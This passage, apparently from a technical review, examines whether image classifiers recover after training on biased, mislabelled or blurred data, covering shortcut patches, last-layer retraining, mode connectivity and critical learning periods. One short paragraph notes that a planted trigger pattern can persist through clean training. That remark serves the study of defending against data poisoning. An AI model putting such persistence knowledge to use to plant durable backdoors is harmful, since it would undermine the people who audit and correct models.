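Prediction-dependent flips also affect half of the automobiles, but the new label is whichever class other than "automobile" the network considers most probable. For example, if the network gives a picture of a car a probability of 0.7 for "automobile" and 0.2 for "truck", a flip changes the label to "truck", and training on that label makes "truck" more probable next time.

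When random flips are spread over nine classes, the true label is still nine times as common as each false one. Here, most false labels for a given car may go to the same class, so the true and false labels can be almost equally common. Small fluctuations in training could then decide which answer the network gives. Zhang and colleagues observed large fluctuations during exposure, with temporarily low automobile accuracy in some runs, but the averages at the end of exposure were between 89.2% and 94.1%, with no trend over exposure length. Final accuracy was 92.3% after the shortest exposure and 92.2% after the longest, and the results from five seeds rule out a loss of much more than 1.5 points. Longer exposure led to neither greater damage nor worse recovery in these runs, but most of them had lost little accuracy by the time clean data returned.

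Self-relabelling is the only one of the five biases that affects every class. At the end of each biased epoch, the network classified the whole training set. The researchers selected the 7.5% of images with the smallest gap in probability between the top two classes and replaced their labels with the network's predictions. The changes accumulated until the recovery phase, when the researchers restored the original labels.

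The share of relabelled images was 36% after 10 epochs, 50% after 20, 58% after 30 and 70% after 50. These figures overstate how many images were mislabelled, because the network's top answer may be correct even when its lead is small. This could be why automobile accuracy stayed above 90% on average in all four conditions. That accuracy also covers only one of the ten classes the bias affects, and it ignores other images misclassified as automobiles, so a network that called every image an automobile would score 100%.

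For this bias, the researchers also measured the *effective rank* of the features, which estimates how many independent directions the network's internal description of the images uses. Features that vary equally in 30 directions and not at all in any other have an effective rank of 30. The effective rank was 36.2 after 10 epochs of exposure and 29.3 after 50. By the end of the recovery phase on clean data, it had fallen further, to 28.0 and 24.7 respectively.

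Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline in rank as a contraction of the network's features, but ordinary training can have the same effect. As a classifier fits its training data, the features of each class gather around a common point, and ten such points span at most nine directions around their centre. The networks with the longest exposure had trained for 40 more epochs than those with the shortest, which could account for their lower rank. Rank also fell further on clean data, which is consistent with this explanation. Separating the effect of the false labels from that of longer training would require a comparison with a network trained only on clean data for the same number of epochs.

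Longer self-relabelling changed more labels and coincided with a lower effective rank, but it did not visibly reduce automobile accuracy. All 20 runs passed the 95% threshold at the first measurement. The final accuracies would be needed to tell whether a small loss remained.

### The same test with 200 classes

The researchers repeated two of the five experiments, the patch and self-relabelling, on the 64-by-64-pixel images of Tiny-ImageNet. The target class was "sports car". The patch measured 8 by 8 pixels, so that it covered the same share of the image as on CIFAR-10, and the other settings were unchanged.

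| Exposure | Patch: accuracy, end of exposure → after recovery | Patch: epochs to threshold | Self-relabelling: accuracy, end of exposure → after recovery | Self-relabelling: epochs to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 36.4 → 44.8 | 2.0 | 44.4 → 46.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 epochs | 46.4 → 47.5 | 2.2 | 58.8 → 43.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 epochs | 38.0 → 48.9 | 3.4 | 44.4 → 50.1 | 1.4 |
| 50 epochs | 40.0 → 44.8 | 2.0 | 41.6 → 46.3 | 1.6 |

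Again, recovery did not steadily worsen with longer exposure to the patch. The patch lowered accuracy in most conditions, and the networks regained it within a few epochs, but results varied widely. After 10 epochs with the patch, the standard deviation across seeds was 22 points.

The epoch count is also unreliable because the class has only 50 validation images. If the clean accuracy is 47%, the threshold is 44.7%, so a network that has fully recovered and one that misses the threshold may differ by about one image. A network whose accuracy swings by several images from epoch to epoch will soon reach the threshold by chance. The replication could have detected a collapse after long exposure, but not a moderate slowing of recovery.

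The results for effective rank are more stable. Effective rank was 162.5 after 10 epochs of self-relabelling and 116.9 after 50, with standard deviations of 8.3 and 5.7. After recovery, the values were 145.1 and 119.3, so the 20 clean epochs reduced the difference from 46 to 26 but did not eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, the clean epochs reduced the difference from 6.9 to 3.3. The difference in total training is a possible cause here too.

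### Conflicting versions of the preprint

*Stable but Wrong* is a preprint whose image experiments have changed considerably between versions. An earlier version, titled *Learning Can Converge Stably to the Wrong Belief under Latent Reliability*, came to a different conclusion about recovery. It also describes training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a faint, consistent change to every image of one class. It compares Adam, plain gradient descent and a new method by Zhang and colleagues that makes smaller updates when the course of training suggests that the data is unreliable. It reports that Adam failed to recover, plain gradient descent recovered eventually but was unstable, and the new method recovered quickly.

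In the August version, networks trained with Adam recovered within about an epoch without any special method. This result deserves more weight than the earlier comparison, which has no figures, because it is reported with accuracies, standard deviations and the number of seeds. The reversal is still a reason for caution. It may stem from a different patch or schedule, and outsiders cannot check this by running the code, which is to be released only on formal publication.

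The October 2026 version omits the recovery phase from its image experiments. It also reports much greater damage from two of the biases. With the patch, automobile accuracy at the end of exposure was 78.1%, 61.7%, 57.8% and 61.9% for the four exposure lengths, with standard deviations of 8 to 18 points. With prediction-dependent flips, it was between 23% and 50%. Random flips again did little harm, with accuracies of about 92 to 94%.

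In the October runs with the patch, most of the damage was present after 20 epochs, so the jump between 30 and 50 epochs in the August version may not be a general pattern. The contrast between the two kinds of label flip is also much clearer in October, which is expected if random flips leave the true label the most common and prediction-dependent flips make a single false label nearly as common. But the only published recovery data for prediction-dependent flips come from the August networks, which ended their exposure at about 90% accuracy. These experiments therefore don't show how fast a network recovers after its accuracy on a class has fallen to 23%.

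The choice of class also limits the results. CIFAR-10 includes trucks, which resemble automobiles, so false labels may affect automobiles differently than they would a class with no similar class in the dataset, such as frogs. The four biases that affected only automobiles might do more harm if they covered several classes at once. The experiments on sports cars don't address these limits, because they again measure only one kind of vehicle.

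### Evidence from other experiments

Research on *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained network, offers a more severe case. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) used manipulated images to make a network lose its ability to recognise one class. Accuracy on that class stayed low while training continued on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy on the lost class reached 99.0% after one epoch of training with its images restored.

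This supports the finding that a network can regain a class very quickly. It also suggests that recovery depends more on what the clean data contains than on the manipulation ending, since further training without the lost class did little to restore it. The high accuracy may overstate the recovery, because it does not count the images of other classes that the network now assigns to the returning one. The experiment also removed a class deliberately and did not compare short and long exposures.

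*Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) reports recovery in LLaVA-1.5, a larger system that answers questions about images. The experiment varied the share of corrupted examples in the fine-tuning data, then continued fine-tuning on clean examples. All the corrupted models improved with 20,000 clean examples, and with more, their performance quickly approached that of a model fine-tuned on clean data, a comparison missing from the CIFAR-10 tables. The experiment did not test how the length of exposure to corrupted data affects recovery.

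Some of the same researchers ran a related experiment in *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, on a ten-class task. For the first 6,000 updates, every example of class 3 was labeled 8 and every example of class 5 was labeled 6. The remaining 14,000 updates used correct labels, and test accuracy reached about 98%. The experiment had no clean phase before the bias, but it shows that a network can recover even when the false label has completely replaced the true one.

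The paper nevertheless claims that the false labels had a lasting internal effect, because the *entropy* of the predictions fell during the biased phase and stayed low once the labels were correct. Entropy measures uncertainty and is low when the network gives nearly all the probability to one class. But low entropy is normal for a network that has learned its task, and the false labels were consistent, so low entropy is expected in both phases. The paper also reports that entropy distinguishes updates in the biased phase from later ones with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But entropy changes during any training run, so early and late updates might differ as much in a network that never received a false label.

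## Whether clean data removes a learned shortcut

Networks trained with the corner patch could recognise unmarked cars again after about an epoch of clean training. But ordinary clean data only show that cars can lack the patch, not that other objects can have it, so the patch may still affect the networks' predictions. In the October 2026 version of *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by correcting biased networks with two sets of pictures that differed only in the patch.

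### The same pictures with and without the patch

The networks were again ResNet-18 classifiers that had trained with a patch on every automobile, but the patch was twice as bright as in the August version. The researchers wanted the networks to start with a strong shortcut, so they decided in advance to choose a brightness at which exposure raised shortcut sensitivity by at least 0.30 in preview runs and left automobile accuracy at 40% or more. The August brightness raised sensitivity by only 0.127 in these runs, and the new one raised it by 0.327.

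After exposure to the biased data, adding the patch changed 33.5% of the networks' predictions on 9,000 test images of the other nine classes, compared with 1.2% before exposure. The biased networks recognised 48.3% of automobiles without the patch.

Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of each biased network on a small set of extra images. About half showed other classes with the patch added and the true label kept, as counterexamples to the learned link between the patch and automobiles. The rest were automobiles without the patch. Because extra images and training could lower shortcut sensitivity by themselves, a matched control used the same images and labels but left out the patch. Another control used randomly chosen images.

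The "update budget" k was 10, 50 or 200. The paper does not define it further, but the design implies that k counts the extra images. If so, a network at k = 50 would receive about 25 marked pictures. It also trained on 5,000 ordinary images per epoch for five epochs, so the marked pictures would make up about 0.5% of its data. The whole correction took roughly 200 updates, half as many as an ordinary CIFAR-10 epoch.

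The table shows the shortcut sensitivity that remained, obtained by subtracting the published reductions from the starting value of 0.335.

| k | Counterexamples | Same images without the patch | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 | 0.254 |

Counterexamples became more effective as their number grew, but using twenty times as many unmarked images made no difference. The drop of 0.08 to 0.09 in both controls therefore probably comes from the 5,000 ordinary images, not the extra ones.

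Zhang and colleagues chose the comparison at k = 50 as the main test before running it. Counterexamples lowered sensitivity by 0.234, compared with 0.087 for the matched control. The difference averaged 0.146 across the five seeds and favored counterexamples in every one. The one-sided Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.03125, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.120 to 0.177, is more informative, although intervals from resampling only five seeds tend to be too narrow.

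Automobile accuracy rose from 48.3% to 80.5% with the counterexamples. The paper gives no such figure for the matched control, which also contained unmarked cars and might have restored much of the accuracy. If it did, the control networks would have looked largely recovered on clean images even though the patch still changed a quarter of their predictions.

It is also unclear why ordinary images lowered sensitivity. They may have altered filters that respond both to the patch and to other edges and corners. They may also have made the network more confident about ships and horses, so that the same response to the patch changed the answer less often. Shortcut sensitivity counts only changes in the top answer, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

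The researchers used distillation, which added a penalty for moving away from the outputs of a reference network. They do not specify whether the reference was the biased network itself. If it was, the penalty worked against unlearning and could have made all the reductions smaller.

The same corrections had little effect on the clean twins, which lacked the shortcut. Their overall accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point, and their sensitivity stayed near 0.010. But the experiment covers only one patch, one class and one architecture, and the experimenters knew exactly which cue to target.

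### Why so few counterexamples have an effect

In the cue model, after an exposure of 100 time units, the core weight took 143 time units to outgrow the cue's weight when the cue was absent, and 1.9 when it was random. If the cue points to the wrong class in 0.5% of examples and is absent from the rest, the time falls from 143 to about 56.

At the start of the clean phase, each of the rare examples that contain the cue produces a gradient at 98% of the maximum, compared with 22% for an example without the cue. Only the rare examples change the cue weight.

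Zhang and colleagues found that the content of the data also mattered in a system that searches for the best point in a five-dimensional space. The system uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of an untested point from measurements at other points. The researchers selected 19 runs in which, after 332 measurements, the model wrongly ranked a broad region A above a narrower region B. Adding up to ten measurements at random points corrected none of these rankings. One measurement near B corrected 13 of them, and five measurements there corrected all 19.

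The researchers refitted this model to the old and new measurements together, so it has no weights left over from earlier training. The random measurements must therefore have failed because of what they left unmeasured. In a neural network, any effect of the old weights would add to this lack of evidence.

### Patterns learned from three pictures

A network may learn a shortcut from very few training images that contain it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to between 3 and 5,000 training images of one class. They used CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each of the three datasets has 50,000 or 60,000 training images.

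Their measure, the *spurious score*, is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1. Unlike shortcut sensitivity, it counts changes too small to alter the answer and ignores changes towards any other class.

When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, three marked pictures were enough to raise the score significantly in all six combinations of dataset and target class. This effect was not visible in ordinary test accuracy, which stayed between 83.7% and 85.7% across all the CIFAR-10 networks, regardless of the pattern or the number of marked pictures.

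Three is not a general threshold, however. The more a pattern changed the pixels, the more easily the networks learned it, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 across datasets. Small squares were much harder to learn, and the deep image classifiers failed to learn them in a comparison of architectures. Zhang and colleagues put a faint patch in the corner of all 5,000 car images. The same patch on only a few of them would probably have no effect on a ResNet.

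Yang and Chaudhuri next tried to remove the learned association by deleting every marked image (between 3 and 100) and continuing training on the remaining data for 70 epochs, as long as the original training. The spurious scores barely changed. A second method, which estimates in a single step how the weights would differ without the deleted images, did no better.

This is the closest available test of clean data that only leaves the cue out, and the shortcut persisted. The target class had thousands of unmarked images from the start, so training did not teach the networks that an image without the pattern belongs to another class. They learned only that the pattern indicates the target class, and the remaining images provide no evidence for or against that because none of them contain the pattern.

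For the digit networks, part of the explanation may be the same as in the cue model, where the cue weight stays frozen. In these fully connected networks, each pixel has its own first-layer weights, whose gradients are proportional to the pixel's brightness. The corners of MNIST images are black, so once the marked images are gone, the weights attached to those pixels get no gradient. Further training can then weaken their effect only by changing later layers. The weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers are less isolated because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image.

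The learning rate may also have limited recovery. The original schedule cut it in three steps from 0.01 to 0.00001, and the paper does not state whether it went back up for the second round. If it didn't, the experiment would underestimate how much a network can recover with clean training.

Somebody could use the same procedure to plant a trigger, a pattern meant to force a chosen answer later. Gradient descent works the same way whether the pattern is in the data by accident or by design, so the result is some evidence that a planted trigger can also persist through clean training.

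### Separate neurons for the cue

Core features can develop without replacing the shortcut, because the two can occupy different parts of the network. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) showed this in *Complexity Matters*, using artificial data in which every relevant input is known. Each example is a string of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label is the product of ten particular entries, which is hard to learn. The shortcut is the product of four other entries, which is much easier to learn and matches the label in 90% of examples.

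A network with 100 hidden neurons first learned the cue and then, more slowly, the true rule. It eventually fitted the true rule perfectly even when the cue agreed with the label in 99% of examples. But nearly all the neurons that had specialised in the cue kept their large weights on the four cue entries, while other neurons came to respond to the ten core entries.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether information about the cue was still present by freezing the hidden neurons and fitting a new output layer to predict the cue instead of the label. The new layer predicted the cue well even after long training. But when the cue agreed with the label in only about 60% of examples, the information faded as the network learned the true rule.

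A short calculation shows why the agreement matters. Let C be the part of the margin that comes from the core neurons, S the part that comes from the cue neurons when the cue is right, and λ the share of examples in which it is right. The loss is then, up to a constant factor,

−λ log φ(C + S) − (1 − λ) log φ(C − S), where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

For λ = 0.9 and C = 0, the loss is lowest at S = 2.20. As C, the network's confidence in the core feature, increases, the best S falls to 1.28 at C = 2 and 1.11 at C = 5. As C grows without limit, the formula from Qiu and colleagues gives a best S of ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 1.10, although they write that it approaches zero. Using a cue that is right nine times out of ten therefore still lowers the loss, however confident the network is in the core feature.

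At λ = 0.5 the best S is zero for every value of C, so training on data in which the cue appears at random reduces the cue's contribution. If the cue is absent, the loss does not depend on S, so its gradient does not change S during clean training. The experiments kept the correlation in the data throughout. They explain how the shortcut can coexist with the core feature, but they do not measure what happens after the bias ends.

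Qiu and colleagues also argue that cue neurons are unlikely to be reused. Under idealised assumptions, the average gradient that would turn such a neuron towards the core inputs is zero. Clean training can then succeed by strengthening other neurons while leaving the cue neurons unchanged.

The evidence for separate neurons is weaker in image classifiers. The researchers refitted the last layer once to predict the class and once to predict the cue, and counted the neurons with large weights in each. On Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds, 135 of the 1,622 active neurons were important for the bird, 72 for the background and only 6 for both. But random selections of 135 and 72 neurons would also have about 6 in common. On CelebA, which consists of celebrity portraits, the overlap was 12, and chance would give about 14. One can therefore read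 the bird and the background from largely different neurons, but an overlap this close to chance does not show that training actively separated them.

### Replacing only the last layer

If a network has learned both the core feature and the cue, it may be enough to change how it combines them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method with four steps:

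1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the usual way.
2. Take a small set of other images in which every class appears equally often with every value of the cue.
3. Run these images through the network and record the activity just before the last layer, without changing any weights.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the recorded activity by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.

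The method works because the last layer sets how much each feature affects the prediction. A landbird photographed over water activates features for the bird and features for the water. The water features may outweigh the bird features in the old last layer. They don't help predict the class in the balanced set, so the new layer gives them little weight. The layers below don't change, so the network still computes the water features.

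Whether clean data removes a learned shortcut depends on whether the network has learned usable core features despite the bias. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and reported *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

| Bird type matches background in training | Worst-group accuracy, test images with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, backgrounds replaced by grey |
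|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds failed on most images in its worst group, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network with balanced training. Testing it only on grey backgrounds would have revealed almost none of the problem.

These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so they had already learned useful features before training on biased data. This pretraining resembles the 30 clean epochs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Without such a start, networks can lack the core features. Qiu and colleagues report that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights did not learn the core feature at all.

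Kirichenko and colleagues tested randomly initialised networks on composite images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the upper half as the cue and the object to classify in the lower half. When the cue was always right in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer raised accuracy to a high level if the object was another digit or a piece of clothing. This worked much less well for photographs of cars and trucks, so the network had not learned that harder feature well enough. When the cue was right in 99% of training images, a network with a new last layer came close to the accuracy of one trained without any cue.

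In the task with ten core entries, Qiu and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on balanced data reduced the average weight of the core neurons from 1.53 to 0.57 and that of the cue neurons from 0.97 to 0.01. The hidden neurons still responded to the cue, but this response had almost no influence on the answer. Refitting on the original biased data left the cue neurons' average weight at 0.16, so the improvement was not due to refitting alone.

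The balanced set contains counterexamples, like the marked pictures in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The cue model suggests that refitting the last layer might help even with data that lack the cue. If the cue neurons are inactive on every clean image, continued training never changes their large old weight. A new last layer starts without that weight, and the regression penalty keeps the new weight at zero because raising it would not improve the fit. Real cue neurons are rarely completely inactive, however, and neither Kirichenko and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues report a comparison of refitting and continued training on data without the cue.

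### Whether fine-tuning reaches a different solution

Clean training usually updates all the layers, and one might expect it to find a solution that relies on core features. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, approached this through the shape of the loss. Two trained networks with the same architecture are two points in the space of all possible weights. They are *mode connected* if a path leads from one to the other without crossing a barrier. More precisely, with t running from 0 to 1 along the path, the loss must satisfy

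loss at t ≤ (1 − t) × loss at the start + t × loss at the end

The simplest path between the two sets of weights is a straight line, which mixes them in changing proportions. A curved path can go around a barrier that lies on the line.

Lubana and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on images with a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position indicated the class. Unlike the automobile patch, this cue appeared in all ten classes. Moving the box to a random position hardly affected the first network's accuracy but greatly lowered the second's, so the two networks had learned different ways to solve the same task.

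Curved paths of low loss between these networks were easy to find, but the straight line between them crossed a barrier of higher loss. The barrier remained after the researchers reordered one network's hidden neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. This step is necessary because swapping two neurons with their connections changes the weights but not what the network computes. Even on the curved paths, the loss rose on at least some of the altered images, such as those with a random box or no box.

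Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new data. Earlier research had found that the straight line between a network's weights before and after fine-tuning usually crosses no barrier, meaning a region of higher loss. In experiments by Lubana and colleagues, the lines between networks with different strategies did cross barriers. They infer that a fine-tuned network may keep the strategy it started with, including any shortcut.

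The geometry makes it plausible that fine-tuning preserves a shortcut, but does not prove it. Lubana and colleagues show that two networks have different strategies if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Networks without a barrier between them can also have different strategies. In the cue model, for example, the loss is convex, so no straight line between two settings of the weights can cross a barrier, yet one setting may rely entirely on the cue and the other entirely on the core feature. Lubana and colleagues therefore write only that fine-tuning a network on clean data "may not improve its robustness".

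They also tested fine-tuning directly and report that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a network's reliance on the cue. They developed an alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which uses the barrier to push the network towards a different strategy. On their artificial datasets, it reduced reliance on the cue more than several other methods, including last-layer retraining. The failure of ordinary fine-tuning is consistent with the persistence that Yang and Chaudhuri found. Fine-tuning may not always fail, however, and the partial drop in sensitivity among Zhang and colleagues' controls suggests that the outcome is a matter of degree.

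### What the clean data has to contain

Data is "clean" when the cue no longer reveals the class, and very different sets of images can meet this definition. For the automobile patch, the effect of each kind of image depends on the rule.

| Correctly labelled picture | "No patch, so not a car" | "Patch, so a car" |
|---|---|---|
| Car without a patch | Contradicts it | No evidence |
| Other object without a patch | Agrees with it | No evidence |
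| Other object with a patch | No evidence | Contradicts it |
| Car with a patch | No evidence | Agrees with it |

Ordinary clean data consist of the pictures in the top two rows. Training on them may weaken the response to the patch indirectly, but only pictures of other objects with a patch penalise that response directly.

Some cues, unlike a patch, can't be removed from an image. Every chest radiograph has a projection, and every photograph of a bird has some background. In the radiographs that Zhang and colleagues selected, the projection was AP (taken from the front) for enlarged hearts and PA (taken from behind) for normal chests. If the recovery phase uses healthy and sick patients in both projections, the data include counterexamples to both parts of the shortcut, namely normal chests in AP and enlarged hearts in PA.

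If a hospital instead corrects the fault by taking every radiograph from behind (PA), the enlarged hearts in the new data contradict the rule that PA means normal. But the new data include no radiographs taken from the front (AP), so the rule that AP means enlarged goes untested. The network could perform well at that hospital for years and still misdiagnose healthy patients at another one that uses AP.

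How a fault ends can matter as much as how long the clean phase lasts. As data collection broadens, a background or projection will often appear with the other classes too, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that even a small share of such images can help. But a mark left by one faulty machine disappears from new images when someone replaces the machine, so counterexamples exist only if somebody knows about the mark and deliberately adds it to new images.

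## Degraded images early in training

Ordinary clean data can leave a shortcut in place because the cue never appears there with the wrong class. After blurred training, however, clean data gives the network plenty of evidence to relearn from, because every image again contains the fine detail that the blur removed. Even so, networks that start with enough blurred training end up less accurate, at least under the learning-rate schedules that researchers first used.

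### Blur in the first epochs

A kitten that cannot see through one eye early in life can permanently lose the use of that eye, while later deprivation does much less harm. Biologists usually explain this by chemical changes in the maturing brain. Achille and colleagues wanted to know whether artificial networks, which have no such chemistry, would show the same pattern.

A nine-layer convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10, first on blurred images and then for 160 epochs on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images (for example, 18% of test images misclassified instead of 6%).

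In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most harm when it started at around epoch 30, while the test accuracy of a normal network is still rising fast. Blur that started much later did little or no harm.

Late blur may be harmless partly because the weights hardly change while it lasts. The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so its total over a 40-epoch window starting at epoch 100 is less than 5% of its total over one starting at epoch 0.

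### Why blur can do more harm than noise

Some drastic changes to the pictures had no lasting effect. When Achille and colleagues trained a network on upside-down images and then switched to upright ones, it soon reached normal accuracy. The same happened when they permuted the class labels. An upside-down ship still has edges, corners and textures, so the detectors a network forms for them stay useful. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of early language exposure in neural speech models, cites this contrast between blurred and flipped images as evidence that networks entrench early learning mainly in low-level representations.

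In another test, Achille and colleagues replaced each training picture with its own fixed pattern of random noise and kept the label. The network could only memorise which pattern belonged to which class, so it learned nothing about real pictures. Training on noise still did less lasting harm than training on blurred pictures.

Achille and colleagues' explanation is that blurred images still contain some information, so the network wrongly learns from them that images have no fine structure. Gradient starvation could be the mechanism. A network trained on blurred pictures recognises ships by their outline and colour. Those features still work on sharp pictures, so many predictions are correct from the start and produce little gradient for detectors of fine detail. Features learned from noise are useless on real pictures, so nearly every prediction is poor and the gradients are large. Achille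 and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but the filters in the first layer are consistent with it. Networks trained on sharp pictures developed many filters for fine detail, whereas those trained on blurred pictures developed only smooth ones, which stayed smooth if the blur ended too late.

Pawlak compared more kinds of damage in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, using a standard set of image corruptions at its highest severity level, 5. Changes in brightness and colour saturation did not measurably reduce final accuracy. Fog, snow and Gaussian blur reduced it by less than 2 percentage points, while pixelation, JPEG compression and the distortion of patterned glass reduced it by more. The loss therefore depends on which information the corruption removes.

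Pawlak also corrupted the images of only some classes, which makes the corruption itself a cue to an image's class. After the return to clean data, the networks often confused the affected classes with the others, although overall accuracy could remain high. Zhang and colleagues added noise to automobile images without such visible harm, but their networks had first trained on clean images for 30 epochs.

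### The learning rate after the blur

Achille and colleagues found critical periods in several settings, including a fully connected network on handwritten digits and networks trained with Adam. The impairment was greater in deeper networks. Without weight decay, the critical period was shorter and sharper, and stronger decay lengthened it. The gradients measured in the first layers did not shrink, which is evidence against the explanation that gradients fade on their way to those layers. ResNet-18, whose design helps gradients reach those layers, had an even sharper critical period than the nine-layer network.

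The falling learning rate is harder to dismiss. A network trained on blurred images for 60 epochs starts its clean training at 16% of the initial learning rate. Because the rate falls by the same percentage each epoch, this network's rate stays at 16% of the fresh network's throughout the 160 clean epochs.

The experiment with a constant learning rate removed this handicap, and the critical period remained. But the constant rate was 0.001, which the falling schedule reaches only after about 128 epochs. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* that ResNet-18 trained at this constant rate had almost twice the usual test error. The constant-rate experiment therefore shows that blur does lasting harm when all updates are small, but it didn't test a clean phase that begins with large updates.

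Pawlak repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18 but reset the learning rate to its initial 0.1 when sharp images replaced the blurred ones. The network first trained on blurred images then had the same schedule as a fresh one, and the gap in final accuracy almost disappeared. Higher restart rates gave better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 blurred epochs widened the gap, because the ordinary schedule would still have used a higher rate.

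The 2017 claim that no amount of further training repairs the damage is therefore too strong. Early blur can still do lasting harm if the learning rate is low when the blur ends. A low rate does not cause lasting harm by itself, since flipped images did none under the same kind of schedule. The evidence for the repair is limited because Pawlak does not state the number of seeds, a small gap remained after blur, and the method worked less well when only some classes had been corrupted.

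### Whether Fisher information explains the critical period

Achille and colleagues proposed a measure of what changes inside the network as the critical period ends. *Fisher information* describes how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. The full measure is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, far too large to compute, so they used its *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries. One can estimate it in four steps:

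1. Give the network a training image and draw a label at random from the probabilities it computes.
2. Calculate the gradient of the logarithm of that label's probability with respect to the weights.
3. Square all the entries of the gradient and add them up.
4. Average the result over many images.

In normal training, the trace rose steeply at first and fell once accuracy began to level off. The network's sensitivity to a temporary period of blurred images followed a similar curve. Achille and colleagues concluded that the network forms strong connections early in training and then loses the ability to redistribute them, which they call a loss of *information plasticity*.

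The analysis of separate layers supports part of this account. In normal training, the middle layers held most of the information. Blurring the training images until epoch 100 shifted it to the higher layers, where it stayed after the images became sharp. If the blur ended earlier, the distribution partly returned to normal. Flipped images hardly changed the distribution, and noise moved information to the lower layers.

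But the trace can fall simply because a network grows more confident, without the network becoming harder to change. For example, a model with one weight and an input of 1 that gives the first of two classes a probability p has a Fisher information of p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If new data then contradict the model's predictions, the gradient of the loss is large again.

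The match between the two curves is also weak evidence of causation. Achille and colleagues fitted one curve to the other using an exponential function with three adjustable parameters, and such a function can easily match two curves that each rise and fall once.

Blur raised the trace and lowered accuracy, but Golatkar and colleagues found that weight decay raised the peak of the trace and improved accuracy. Across their networks, the correlation between peak trace and test accuracy was 0.92. The correlation for the final trace was only 0.29 and was not statistically significant. They acknowledge the conflict with the blur study and suggest that very high and very low values of the trace may both be harmful.

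Achille and colleagues also interpret the trace of the Fisher information as the curvature of the loss. They think the network passes through a narrow, steep region into a wide valley, where it is trapped if the data change. Pawlak's restarts suggest that large updates can still get it out. Current evidence shows that the rise and fall of Fisher information accompanies the critical period, but not that it causes the critical period.

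### Two sensors, one of them blurred

A fault in one of two inputs can leave damage that barely shows in a network's accuracy. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) split each CIFAR-10 picture into left and right halves and sent them through separate pathways, like two eyes. The network added the outputs of the two pathways and processed the sum in shared layers. The researchers blurred the right half during the first epochs, then trained the network for 180 epochs with both halves sharp.

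To find out which half the network used, the researchers kept one half fixed, varied the other and measured how much each unit near the output changed. For each unit they calculated

relative source variance = (variance due to left − variance due to right) / (variance due to left + variance due to right)

A value of 1 means the unit responds only to the left half, −1 means only to the right half, and 0 means equally to both. After normal training, the values clustered around 0. After a long enough period of blur on the right, nearly all units responded only to the left half, even though the right half had since been sharp for 180 epochs.

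Test accuracy also fell as the blur lasted longer, but much less sharply, because half of a picture is often enough to identify the object. As with a hidden shortcut, measuring accuracy alone would miss most of the change. The deficit would matter more if the left input later failed.

In a second experiment, both halves were sharp but came from different pictures, and the correct label was that of the left or right picture with equal probability. After long exposure to these images, nearly every unit responded to only one half. This kind of fault did more damage when a larger network was trained to recognise human actions from two frames of a video, a task that requires both inputs. Taking the frames from unrelated videos for 20 of the 120 training epochs lowered final accuracy by up to 20%, depending on when the fault occurred.

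The same architecture was much less sensitive when it first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the two frames. One frame helps fill in the other, so training on this task favors units that combine them. The comparison is not fully controlled, since the reconstruction runs were longer and used a different learning rate. Kleinman and colleagues obtained similar results for blur with several initial learning rates and with a constant rate of 0.0005. They do not report a restart like Pawlak's, so we don't know whether a restart would bring the neglected sensor back into use.

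### How one pathway wins

In a simpler model, a short interruption can determine which pathway a network uses. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks whose layers only multiply and add. Two pathways, A and B, receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. Each feature of the task has a target strength s, and the pathways' contributions, a and b, must add up to s.

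If all layers of a pathway have equal weights, the equations reduce to one rule. With D layers, the contribution of A grows at the rate

da/dt = D × a^(2−2/D) × (s − a − b)

and the same rule holds for b. The competition then proceeds as follows:

1. Both pathways start with small contributions. The researchers block learning in B, so only a grows.
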